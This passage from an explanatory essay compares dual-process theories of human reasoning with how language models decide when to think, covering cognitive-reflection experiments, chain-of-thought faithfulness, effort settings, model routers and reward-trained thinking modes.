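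The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't quite describe what Evans and Stanovich believe. They do predict that some features go together under stated conditions, for example that correct answers will depend on working memory when a problem is unfamiliar and has a tempting wrong answer. *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that their revised defence fails as well. One complaint, which it credits to Sloman, is that the new theories cover too much. Type 1 is certainly a mixed category, since it now includes emotional regulation, innate abilities and habits people have practised for years.

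The latest experiment supports a single-process account. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between two stocks in 60 problems. For each pair, participants saw four experts' predictions of whether each stock would do well, and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and quickly, and the other to reflect and take their time. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds per choice and made the statistically best choice 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group.

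The researchers compared several models of how people might have decided. The most successful, a network in which the experts' predictions and the two options strengthen or weaken one another until it settles on one option, best described 59% of participants. The others seemed to add up weighted predictions or use simpler rules. The instructions did not significantly affect which model best fitted each participant (p = .288). If deliberation meant switching to a different process, more people in the reflective group should have seemed to calculate step by step.

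The experiment can't settle the matter. With about 60 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate change in strategy, and 5.6 seconds is long enough for some deliberation. All the information was also on the screen, and people could weigh it up without producing anything new. To work out 17 × 24, however, people have to produce intermediate results.

The critics' strongest case is against the long lists of features attributed to the two systems, and most comparisons with language models use these lists. A writer who calls a model's quick answers System 1 because they are fast and often wrong relies on the part of the theory that its defenders have largely given up. But the comparison doesn't need two kinds of thinking. It could start from the weaker claim, which Kruglanski and Gigerenzer could accept, that people sometimes answer at once and sometimes work longer, and that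 the extra work sometimes improves the answer.

### Whether a model's two ways of answering match

A model can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, but writers disagree about what this corresponds to in people and have given the same technology opposite labels. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, suggest that language models are "System 1 machines by design" because they learn statistical associations. Roitman calls them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one token at a time. Each label depends on one feature from the old lists for System 1 and System 2, and the defining features that Evans and Stanovich kept are a better test.

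The closest thing a language model has to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at once, including the question and everything it has written so far. The window can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas people can keep about four things in mind. Someone working out 17 × 24 may forget 340 while calculating 68, but a model that has written 340 can consult it exactly. So the context window is more like a sheet of paper than like working memory. Its use also doesn't distinguish answering with reasoning from answering without it, because a model that answers a question about a long contract directly uses the window just as much as one that reasons first.

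A model can do only a limited number of dependent operations in one pass, and writing out its reasoning gets around that limit. Human deliberation uses up working memory rather than getting around its limits, which is why people deliberate badly when they also have to remember a pattern of dots. Psychologists' findings about mental load therefore don't transfer to models without further evidence.

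Type 1 processing is also supposed to be autonomous. A forward pass fits this well, since the network automatically processes whatever text it receives. But a chain of thought consists only of forward passes, so by this test a reasoning model does only Type 1 processing and saves the text it produces for later steps. The title of the forum post that quotes Melnikoff and Bargh suggests that human deliberation may be built in much the same way. If so, fast and slow answers, in both people and models, differ in what is kept from one step to the next rather than in the steps themselves.

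The best support for the comparison is cognitive decoupling, or reasoning about suppositions. A model can write "suppose the ball costs 10 cents", find that the total comes to $1.20, and reject the supposition. It is less clear how well models keep suppositions apart from facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that wrong answers were more common when a model's reasoning contained invented facts, and in experiments by Gema and colleagues, models used irrelevant numbers in their answers. People make such mistakes too, but a model has no separate store of beliefs to protect from what it writes while reasoning.

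Evans and Stanovich hold that two truly different types of processing would use distinct cognitive and neural systems. A language model uses the same network and weights whether or not it deliberates before answering. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested an alternative in which a second network deliberates and passes its results to the first as lists of numbers instead of words. As a control, they gave a single network the same number of extra positions to compute in.

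With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the best two-network design averaged 48.5% on five standard tests, against 48.1% for a single network with about half as many weights. With a small version of Alibaba's Qwen-3, the pair's lead was much larger, 49.4% to 40.7%. But on tests of mathematical and logical reasoning, the single network nearly matched the pair with both models, and the second network had developed little specialization. The researchers concluded that the current designs mostly add computation. Forcing the two networks to specialize during training helped on some puzzles but made the model worse at ordinary language. Both models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might gain more from dividing the work. So far, there is little sign that a model needs a separate deliberative part to reason.

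### Errors that models share with people

The best-known evidence that the two pairs behave alike comes from Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski, who gave trick problems to ten generations of OpenAI's models. Reese (2023) describes the work in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*. One problem asks how long lilies take to cover half a lake if the area they cover doubles every day and they fill the lake in 10 days. The answer is nine days, though five comes to mind first. Fewer than 40% of people got problems like this right.

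GPT-3 solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and about 80% of its responses were the tempting wrong answers. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it always reasoned step by step. It then solved about 30%, and tempting wrong answers fell to about 25%.

GPT-3's pattern of errors is less human than these figures first suggest. After the instruction, the share of tempting answers fell by 55 percentage points, but the share of other wrong answers rose from roughly 15% to about 45%, so different mistakes replaced more than half of the tempting answers that disappeared. Written reasoning stopped GPT-3 from making the human error but did not make it much good at the problems. When Frederick's participants were wrong, they mostly gave the tempting answer.

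The likeness faded as models improved. ChatGPT-4 solved nearly 80% of the problems with written reasoning, and still did better than people when the researchers prevented it from reasoning. Kosinski took this as evidence that models' intuitions may be better than ours. PsyPost's *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans* reports another possibility, that such problems had appeared in the models' training data and the models solved them from memory. Neither explanation would be strange in a person, since after a little training Franiatte and colleagues' participants also began to solve such problems at once. So we can't assume that a model's fast answer is a System 1 error, even on problems designed to produce one. These models are now several generations old, and the results are best read as a record of earlier systems.

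In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning changes how models respond to nudges. A nudge is a change in how options appear that steers people without restricting their choice. Some nudges, such as a preselected default, are thought to work automatically, while others, such as information about what other people do, are thought to work through reflection. If written reasoning resembles deliberation, it should make models less susceptible to the first kind and might make them more susceptible to the second.

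The researchers had 3,600 AI agents shop in a simulated online grocery, modelled on an earlier experiment with people. Each agent chose one product in each of six categories, with reasoning either off or set high. The agents ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both nudges, a default and a social cue, affected the agents' choices. On average, more reasoning made agents less likely to follow the default and more likely to follow the social cue.

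This counts in favour of the comparison, because the theory suggested a pattern that we would not expect if more reasoning just removed bias. However, reasoning weakened the effect of the default mainly in the larger models and strengthened the effect of the social cue mainly in the smaller ones, so the average may not describe any single model well. An agent that thinks harder about which yoghurt to buy may also reasonably treat other shoppers' choices as evidence of quality, which could explain the stronger effect of the social cue without a second system. Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel functional rather than mechanistic, and point out that the models have none of the mental architecture that the theory assumes. If a system without two types of thinking can produce the pattern, finding it in people is weaker evidence that they have two types.

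Abramski and colleagues looked for the difference between System 1 and System 2 in knowledge instead of behaviour. They built networks of words from free associations, such as doctor to sick, to represent System 1, and from dictionary definitions and categories to represent System 2. In people, the two kinds of network had distinct structures, and gender stereotypes were weaker in the System 2 networks. In two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the structures were not distinct and their relation to bias was inconsistent.

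The researchers conclude that people and models regulate bias differently. However, the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, while the models generated their own. WordNet may contain fewer stereotypes because its editors kept them out, even if ordinary people hold them. A fairer test would also ask ordinary people for definitions.

### Comparing how people and models reason

Comparing errors leaves out most of what happens between the question and the answer. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to compare that directly in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. From research in cognitive science they compiled 28 elements of reasoning, in four groups:

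- properties that good reasoning keeps throughout, such as consistency;
- control over one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy or judging whether a task is solvable;
- ways of organizing knowledge, for instance by cause, by time or in a hierarchy;
- operations, such as checking a step, breaking a problem into parts or working backwards from the goal.

A child building a spaceship from LEGO uses several of these elements when she decides to start with the body, notices that a wing won't hold, and tries a shorter one. The researchers marked where each element appeared in about 192,000 pieces of reasoning by 18 models and in 54 recordings of people thinking aloud.

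People did more abstract, conceptual thinking, while models more often listed surface details and worked forwards step by step. The difference mattered most on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas or diagnosing a fault, where successful attempts drew on a wide range of elements but models narrowed to a few rigid strategies. Models sometimes showed the more useful habits, but didn't use them when the problem called for it.

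To test whether this mattered, the researchers prompted models to follow the structure of successful attempts. On a diagnosis problem, for instance, a model would first consider how to approach the diagnosis, then which general factors might be involved, then how they could cause the fault. Performance rose by up to 66.7% on open-ended problems and held steady on well-defined ones.

That experiment is the most useful part of the study, because an element could correlate with success just by appearing more often on easy problems. But 66.7% is the best case rather than a typical one. The human data are also limited, since 54 recordings can't cover as much variety as 192,000 model attempts. People speaking aloud also leave out much that a model would write down, so some of the difference between people and models may come from comparing speech with writing.

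The same team classified 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models by the elements of reasoning they considered. About 60% covered breaking problems into parts and 55% covered putting steps in order, but only 16% covered self-awareness, meaning a model's assessment of what it knows and whether it can solve the task. Self-awareness is the element closest to Reder's feeling of knowing and to knowing when to stop, and it is one of the elements the team links to success. Any influence psychology has had on research into reasoning models has therefore mostly not come from work on when to think.

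The evidence is mixed on whether the pairs behave alike. The PNAS correlation supports the comparison, but deliberation reliably hurts models on only half of the tasks where it hurts people. The similarity has to be established for each task, and it may not hold for the next model.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model got its answer

Any comparison based on the content of a chain of thought assumes that the text reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it does. The term can mean that the model would have answered differently without the steps, or that the steps state the actual reasons for the answer.

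A shopping agent might pick the preselected yoghurt and write that it chose it for its price. The price may have had some influence, but if the agent would have picked whichever yoghurt was preselected, the explanation omits the deciding factor. A model can also use a chain of thought that isn't a true explanation of its answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the repeated "Let me think." improved the answers without explaining them.

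Sceptics have good evidence that models don't use many of their reasoning steps. Research reported in Quanta Magazine found that models did almost as well on maths questions with half their steps removed. This may overstate how many steps go unused, because a model that loses a line of working can sometimes recompute it, as a person would. Still, it is hard to believe that every step contributed to the answer.

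The best argument on the other side is that a model can do only so much in a single pass. It can't reliably follow a ball through a thousand shuffles without writing down where the ball is, so if it gets the answer right, the written positions are very probably its real working. When a model could have answered a question at once, it may not have used the steps it wrote. We should therefore expect written reasoning to be most faithful on problems too long to do in a single pass, and least faithful on short questions and matters of judgement.

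People also give explanations that leave out the biases behind their answers. According to Evans and Stanovich, most people who solve a reasoning problem can explain how they did it, but they know of no one who has given a bias as the reason for a wrong answer. One such bias is matching, in which people choose cards because the rule mentions them. These people explain their choice in terms of logic. So human explanations, too, are more trustworthy when the person had to work the answer out. But people usually explain themselves after answering, while a model's chain of thought feeds into everything it writes next, so a bad reason there can make the answer itself worse.

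The 28 elements in Kargupta and colleagues' study therefore describe what models write, which may differ from what they compute. Their prompting experiment reduces this worry, since changing the structure of the text changed the results, but doesn't remove it. A prompt that names the relevant factors might also help by eliciting useful facts, however the text is then structured.

### Function, algorithm and purpose

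Whether psychology can inform the design of thinking modes depends on what exactly is being compared. Kargupta and colleagues organize their elements with the help of a distinction drawn by David Marr, who studied vision. Marr separated the problem that a system solves from the steps by which it solves it, and both from the physical machinery. For the System 2 comparison, it helps to distinguish three claims:

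- **Function:** people and models show similar behaviour, such as fewer tempting errors after more thought.
- **Algorithm:** they get there by similar steps, using similar stores of information.
- **Purpose:** they face the same problem, which is to spend limited thinking where it does most good.

The objections affect these claims very differently.

| Objection | Function | Algorithm | Purpose |
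|---|---|---|---|
| People may have only one kind of thinking | Holds, as more or less thought | Unclear what the model should match | Holds |
| A model has one network and a large, exact context window | Holds | Mostly fails | Holds, with different limits |
| Models and people often err differently | Holds on some tasks only | Further weakened | Holds |
| Written steps may not be the real working | Holds for answers and lengths | Can't be read off the text | Holds |

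Most defenders of the comparison claim only similarity of function. Hagendorff and his co-authors wrote that they did not mean to equate artificial and human thinking, which typically work in fundamentally different ways. According to PsyPost, they argue for using psychological tests because large models have become hard to understand from their design, and psychologists have long experience of studying the human mind, another capable and opaque system. This is a good reason to borrow psychologists' methods, such as matched problems with and without a trap, but a weaker reason to borrow their conclusions. Similar behaviour supports predictions about tasks like those already tested, and even those predictions can quickly go out of date, as they did with GPT-4.

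Kosinski is less cautious in the interview with Reese. He asks why we accept an ability as understanding in a person but look for another explanation when a model has it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects the comparison just because models are machines, but the best objections concern particular differences, such as the size of the context window, that change what we should expect a model to do.

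The algorithmic claim would be the most useful if true, because developers could then copy remedies and warning signs directly from people, but it has the least support. The human limit of about four variables per step, or the effect of a memory load, may have no counterpart in a model. A developer would need an experiment to find out, and the evidence would then come from that experiment rather than from the comparison with people.

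The claim about purpose holds up against all four objections, but psychology deserves little credit for it. The cost-benefit rule came from artificial intelligence, and bounded optimality from computer science. Even if people and models face the same problem, the best solution may differ. Deliberation takes a person time and effort, while a model's reasoning costs its operator money and makes its user wait. A company that runs thousands of copies at once might sensibly have them reason about questions that a tired person should answer by guessing.

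Psychology can suggest signs that take little effort to check and that people use instead of calculating the benefit of deliberating. Candidates include familiarity, a weak first answer and a conflict between two answers. Each works in people for reasons that may not apply to a model. Familiarity is useful to Reder's participants because they have usually seen the questions they can answer before, but a language model's training data covers almost every kind of question in some form, including many that the model gets wrong.

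## How thinking modes decide when to think

Something has to start a language model's thinking, as it does a person's. In current products, this may be the user, a separate program that chooses which model answers, or the model itself. Token budgets are also common, but they limit thinking rather than start it. Companies have moved quickly between these designs since 2025, and their stated reasons are the best public evidence of what shaped the designs.

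### Switches and effort settings

ChatGPT leaves much of the choice of when to think to its users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying customers use a slider to choose between Instant, meant for everyday questions, and several levels of thinking, some of which are available only with more expensive subscriptions. People on the free plan can press a button called Think for harder questions. In both cases a person judges that a question is hard, so the push to deliberate comes from outside the model, much as De Neys's employee is pushed to deliberate when his officemate corrects him.

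Users are not well placed to judge when a model should think, because they seldom know which questions it can answer at once. Someone who is wrongly sure that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents also has no reason to turn on thinking mode.

Developers who build their own products on a model usually set its effort level instead. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max". It recommends "none" for voice assistants, quick look-ups and classification, "low" for work that needs tools or decisions in several steps, and "high" for hard reasoning and difficult debugging. Unlike an on-off switch, an effort setting leaves the model some choice over how much to think. OpenAI says that at every level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder about complex ones.

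Developers can no longer turn off thinking in some of the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets effort to "none", and Google Cloud offers no way to turn off thinking in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, always reason, and do so at maximum effort unless a developer lowers it, according to Tinfoil, a company that hosts them. Reder's participants could recall an answer instead of calculating it, but with these models the only choice left is how much to calculate.

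### Budgets that stop thinking

A token budget is a maximum length for the chain of thought. In late 2025, Anthropic advised developers using Claude Opus 4.5 to pick an effort level and then set a budget to suit the complexity of the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had a similar control. If developers didn't set it, the model adjusted the length of its own thinking, up to 8,192 tokens.

A budget resembles the deadlines that psychologists impose, but people who know they have five seconds hurry and make more mistakes at each step. By contrast, Google's *Gemini thinking* says that Gemini's limit on total output is a hard cutoff, which doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may return nothing, and the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI suggests that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

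Developers also have to set budgets for questions they haven't seen, and a limit high enough for a proof won't shorten an overlong answer to 2 + 2. Anthropic has since dropped fixed budgets from its newer models. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud service, states that Claude Opus 4.6 reliably performs better when it decides how much to think than when it has a fixed budget. Amazon gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for work that mixes easy and hard requests.

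### Routers that pick a model

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to spare users the choice of when to use reasoning. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a single system that switched automatically. A program called a router read each request and sent it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the routing depended on the type of conversation, the expected complexity, the need for tools, and anything the user had said about what they wanted.

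Only expected complexity is closely related to the triggers of deliberate reasoning that psychologists study. By October OpenAI was also routing sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. It stopped after an update made the fast model equally good at handling them.

The router did not last as the default for most people. In December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder linked the change to users' unwillingness to wait for reasoning models, which can take minutes. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for paying users because it had observed that they preferred faster answers. The Decoder reported that by GPT-5.4 automatic switching had moved into a settings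 menu, after many users had found the routing opaque. Business customers who select Instant can still let ChatGPT switch to thinking automatically.

This history shows what OpenAI was weighing when it changed the design, but it doesn't show that the router chose badly. Under the cost-benefit rule, a user's time counts against thinking, so a router that improved accuracy could still have sent too many people to a slow model.

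The best evidence on how well routers choose comes from Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. They compared these with a random router that sent a fixed share of questions, picked by chance, to Claude Opus 5 and the rest to the much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the share set to make the total cost equal. No commercial router beat it. Thirteen of the 14 configurations did significantly worse, one by more than 10 percentage points, and the remaining one had learned from the researchers' own training questions.

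The routers hardly responded to difficulty. On a scale from 0 (no relation between a question's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model) to 1 (perfect agreement), none scored above 0.20. Most sent nearly all of a benchmark's questions to a single model. A router trained on hard maths questions may send every maths question to the expensive model, even trivial ones. Reder's participants made a similar mistake with 23 # 27.

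Wang and colleagues argue that part of the fault lies in how the industry scores routers. Under a standard model of test results, the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

The table applies this to a weak model with an ability of 0 and a strong one with an ability of 2.

| Difficulty of the question | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from using the strong one |
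|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| −1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 22 points |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

The strong model's gain in accuracy is greatest on moderately hard questions and almost none on the hardest, which both models get wrong. A router scored on accuracy per dollar will therefore neglect the hardest questions. The researchers propose scoring routers partly on how often they send hard questions to the strong model, because they think users would want the better model to try. They acknowledge that this is a judgement and that readers may disagree.

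There is a good case for rejecting it. If neither model can solve a question, the failure that uses less computation is better, just as there is no reason to deliberate about a coin toss. The table also suggests that a model shouldn't think whenever a question looks complex, because the value of thinking rises with complexity only up to a point.

The study is limited as evidence about thinking modes because its six routers chose between models, not between thinking and not thinking, and ChatGPT's own router was not among them. It also used single questions in English, with one answer from each model. Routing between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 had little potential benefit because Gemini scored only 1.6 points lower at 4% of the cost, so even a router that knew each question's true difficulty did no better than chance on this pair.

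### Models that decide for themselves

Anthropic now lets the model decide when to think. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude judges how complex each request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question directly, but it thinks before responding to a multistep maths problem or a tricky bug. Google similarly says that Gemini, by default, automatically adjusts its thinking to the complexity of the request.

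The developer can change how readily Claude thinks but can't set a fixed amount of thinking. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At medium, the default for Claude Opus 5.5, it thinks moderately and may skip thinking on simple queries. At high, it thinks on most requests that would benefit, and at the maximum it thinks most readily and with no limit on length. No level guarantees that Claude will think. In the version that Amazon documented earlier in 2026, the model had less discretion, since Claude Opus 4.6 almost always thought at its default setting.

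Developers can also tell Claude in words when to think. Anthropic suggests telling it that thinking adds delay and is worthwhile only when it will meaningfully improve the answer, typically on problems that need multistep reasoning, and that it should respond directly when in doubt. To encourage thinking, developers can tell it that a task involves multistep reasoning. This rule is based on the number of steps a problem needs, which is one of the triggers psychologists have proposed and the one with the best support in experiments on models.

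Anthropic's advice about doubt may not reverse Thompson's theory, because the two concern different kinds of doubt. In Thompson's theory, people think again when they doubt that an answer is right. Anthropic's advice is about doubt over whether thinking would help. Someone guessing a coin toss can doubt the guess and still be sure that more thought won't improve it.

Anthropic describes these instructions as shifting a "thinking threshold", which sounds like the threshold in De Neys's model. But De Neys specifies a quantity that has to cross the threshold, while Anthropic only gives examples of complex requests.

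In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Claude Fable 5.2 still thought when asked to answer without deliberating, and the company recommends lowering the effort setting instead. When Claude uses tools, it usually does most of its reasoning before the first action, and it may not reason at all in later requests that only process a tool's results. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. Some of this is sensible, because a plan made at the start can serve for many steps, but later questions can be just as hard.

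### Training the choice with rewards

Anthropic and Google don't explain how their models learned to judge complexity, but academic and industrial researchers have published several ways to teach it. The survey *Fast, Slow, and Tool-augmented Thinking for LLMs* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two early ones. AdaCoT uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to judge whether a query is complex enough to need a chain of thought. AdaptThink treats the choice as a constrained problem in which the model should answer directly as often as it can without losing accuracy.

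*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) shows the usual steps. The model begins every reply with a control token that either opens a chain of thought or skips it. Researchers first teach it both formats by training it on examples. They then use reinforcement learning, with one reward for correct answers, which a program checks, and another for shorter replies.

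The simplest such reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts a small penalty λ for every token. The table uses invented figures and a λ of 0.0001 points per token.

| Question | Answering directly | Average reward | Thinking first | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% right, 50 tokens | 0.975 | 99% right, 1,000 tokens | 0.89 |
| Hard | 30% right, 50 tokens | 0.295 | 80% right, 3,000 tokens | 0.50 |
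| Hopeless | 2% right, 50 tokens | 0.015 | 3% right, 10,000 tokens | −0.97 |

Thinking earns more only on the hard question. In general it pays when

p₁ − p₀ > λ × (extra tokens)

which is Russell and Wefald's rule with the price of the tokens as the cost. So a reward for accuracy minus length trains metareasoning in their sense, although researchers more often describe the aim as curing overthinking. The model doesn't do the sum. It learns a habit from the results, much as Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people do.

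If the penalty for thinking were three times as high, thinking about the hard question would score −0.10 and answering directly would score 0.285, so the model would do best never to think. The penalty can't be set from psychological findings, because it depends on what a token costs the company and how long its users will wait.

Training can go wrong even with a reasonable penalty for thinking. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports that its model soon stopped thinking about any question, however complex. The paper attributes this to ordinary reinforcement learning treating every token alike, although the first token chooses the mode and the rest carry it out. The researchers fixed this by rewarding the first token separately. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained only the first token. Models of several families and sizes learned to think selectively,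 with about 2% of the training computation that earlier methods needed.

The opposite failure is a model that always reasons. It can't learn which questions it could have answered directly, so AdaptThink makes sure that both reasoning and direct answers appear in training. *Ada-RS* (2026) tested models on choosing the right software tool for a request. A model trained to imitate good examples reasoned about half the time, but at length. A model trained on pairs of better and worse replies still always reasoned. When Ada-RS filtered the candidate training examples with a reward for efficiency, the model reasoned much less often and kept its accuracy.

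A model can also learn to choose among more than two modes. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) had a small 1.5-billion-parameter model open each reply by choosing no thinking, short thinking or long thinking. It scored 78.2% on 500 unseen maths problems, close to its accuracy before training. It was more accurate when it chose no thinking or short thinking than when it chose long thinking, which the researchers take as evidence that it sorts problems by difficulty. That inference is fair, since random sorting should not have put the problems it found easy into the two briefer modes. Testing how well it sorts them would require running each problem in all three modes and checking whether the model chose the one with the best return.

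Choosing a mode with the first token is much like pressing Reder's "retrieve" or "calculate" button. The network has already processed the whole question by then, so estimating whether it needs to reason takes almost no extra computation, just as the feeling of knowing in the SAC model is a by-product of reading. This similarity suggests that a model, like a person, might associate certain wording with easy problems and then answer immediately when a problem with that wording has been changed to make it hard. Reder's operator-switched problems would test this well.

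Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a small predictor beside it. ThinkSwitcher, which Jia and colleagues also describe, estimates from the question how often the model would succeed with a short chain of thought and with a long one. It chooses the long chain if the predicted success rate is higher by more than a set margin. Of these designs, it comes closest to explicitly calculating the value of thinking. But it uses the same margin for every question, as if all long chains required the same amount of computation, and it can choose the wrong chain when its predictions are inaccurate.

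### Gating on confidence

All the methods that choose a mode from the question alone estimate its complexity before the model attempts an answer. Jia and colleagues contrast them with methods that use the model's confidence, its estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be correct. A simple version resembles the default-interventionist model of human reasoning: the language model answers quickly, then reasons only if its confidence in that answer is low. UnCert-CoT does something similar when writing code. It measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens, and samples several long chains of thought when the spread suggests uncertainty.

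DynaThink accepts a fast answer when repeated attempts converge on it in few reasoning steps, and otherwise sends the question to a slower procedure. Disagreement among the attempts resembles conflict between intuitions. If we treat each answer's share of the attempts as its strength in De Neys's formula for uncertainty, a 3–2 split among five attempts gives U = 1 − |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.8, and five identical answers give 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the model would think longer only in the first case.

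This kind of gate can fail in the same way people do. If all five attempts give 10 cents, the model never starts reasoning. The gate also requires five answers instead of one, although that may take little compute compared with a long chain of thought.

ThinkNoThink, another method in the survey, generates a fast and a slow answer at the same time and stops the slow one as soon as the two agree. This is almost identical to Sloman's parallel model. Evans and Stanovich's objection about limited working memory applies less here because a computer can run two processes side by side, but the method still spends computation on the slow answer to every question until the two agree.

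A language model's confidence can also determine when it stops reasoning. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at points where its reasoning changes direction, and ends the reasoning once confidence in that answer is high enough. If the required confidence fell over time, as in Ackerman's model, such a method could give up on questions where confidence never rises.

All of this depends on confidence tracking correctness, and language models tend to be overconfident. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) looked for better signals in appraisal theory, a psychological theory of how people evaluate their situation, including the effort it will take and their ability to cope. They had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, then rate their confidence and six other qualities from 1 to 10, including effort, ability and how pleasant the task was.

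The test measured how well each rating separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best rating, usually effort or ability, beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on the kind of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Pleasantness and the other emotional scales were of little use.

Effort predicted failure best on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence predicted it best on tasks that required recall. This fits the distinction between working out an answer and recalling it, since it makes sense to ask how hard a calculation was and whether one can recall a fact. The pattern was less clear when the researchers grouped the tasks by subject, such as coding or science.

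The main experiments asked models for ratings after they answered, which is too late to decide whether to think first. The researchers also found that these scales gave more reliable signals when models rated themselves in advance, but they did not use the ratings to switch reasoning on and off. A model that expects to fail may fail with reasoning too, so researchers would still need to show that a signal that predicts failure also predicts gains from thinking.

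### Sorting actions into System 1 and System 2

*DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses dual-process theory to classify the work of research agents, which are models that look for information on the web over many steps. These agents mostly alternate between writing a query (Search) and choosing a page from the results (Visit). In the study, they reasoned for 1.65 to 2.95 times as many tokens before a Search as before a Visit.

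To measure how uncertain an agent was about an action a made up of n tokens, the researchers averaged how improbable each token was:

H(a) = (1/n) Σ −log p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i, given everything before it. When the agents skipped reasoning, they were less certain about Searches than Visits, and reasoning reduced uncertainty much more for Searches. Many queries could be reasonable, whereas a page has to come from a short list.

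They then removed reasoning from one kind of action at a time, on 103 questions from a benchmark called GAIA.

| Agent's model | Reasoning before every action | No reasoning before Visit | No reasoning before Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker | 63.1% | 64.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 | 29.1% | 28.2% | 23.3% |

Skipping the reasoning before Visits changed the score by one question out of 103 for each of two quite different models. When they skipped it before Searches, both answered six fewer questions correctly. That difference is small, but it appeared in both models and matches the measure of uncertainty. DualSpec therefore has a small model reason about Searches and a large model choose Visits without reasoning, while the main model checks their suggestions. With DualSpec, agents ran up to 3.28 times as fast with comparable accuracy.

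Zhong and colleagues call Search a System 2 action and Visit a System 1 action. The labels are loosely apt, but the design would work as well without them because it sorts actions by measurement. The quantity measured is closer to De Neys's uncertainty, which is high when several options have similar support, than to the demands on working memory by which Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing.

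### How psychology entered these designs

Psychology influenced a design if the design would have been different without it. By that standard, it has had very little influence on most thinking modes, which address engineering problems that would exist without the two-system theory of thinking. OpenAI explains its effort levels in terms of speed, cost and quality, and it changed ChatGPT's router and thinking times after observing what users preferred. Anthropic presents adaptive thinking as a way to handle workloads that mix trivial and complex requests. Kim and colleagues, like most researchers who use rewards to train models when to think, start from the problem that reasoning models use a lot of computation on easy questions.

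Others use psychology's terms to organize designs that arose for other reasons. Roitman's handbook takes its terms from Kahneman, but its case for fast models is based on price and delay. A general language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. Jia and colleagues devote a section to metacognition, dual-process theory and cognitive load, and write that cognitive science continues to inspire the design of language models, but they don't trace any particular method to a psychological experiment. The methods they review rely on checkable answers, token counts and probabilities.

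*Beyond Confidence* offers the best evidence that psychology has influenced this work. It took its scales from psychology, predicted that the most useful one would vary with the task, and found a signal that engineers who considered only confidence might have missed. However, it improved the prediction of errors, and no thinking mode yet depends on that improvement.

| Design | What starts the thinking | Nearest idea in psychology | Role of psychology |
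|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's slider | The user | An outside prompt to think | None stated |
| GPT-5's router | Expected complexity, tools, stated wishes | Feeling of knowing, in a separate program | None stated |
| Claude and Gemini | The model's judgement of complexity | A threshold for deliberating | None stated |
| A rewarded first token | A habit learned from results | Learned value of thinking | Mostly none; saves computation |
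| Agreement between attempts | Disagreement | Conflict between intuitions | Survey describes it in dual-process terms |
| DualSpec | The type of action | Conflict or uncertainty | Vocabulary |
| Self-ratings of effort and ability | Nothing yet | Feeling of knowing, appraisal | Source of the hypotheses |

Missing citations are weak evidence that psychology had no influence, because companies publish little about how they train models, and an engineer who has read Kahneman may borrow an idea without crediting it. But the two fields could easily have reached similar ideas independently. Anyone who has to limit the use of a process that takes a lot of time or computation is likely to think of checking how hard a question looks, how sure the quick answer is and how much the extra work would help.

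### A written list or a learned policy

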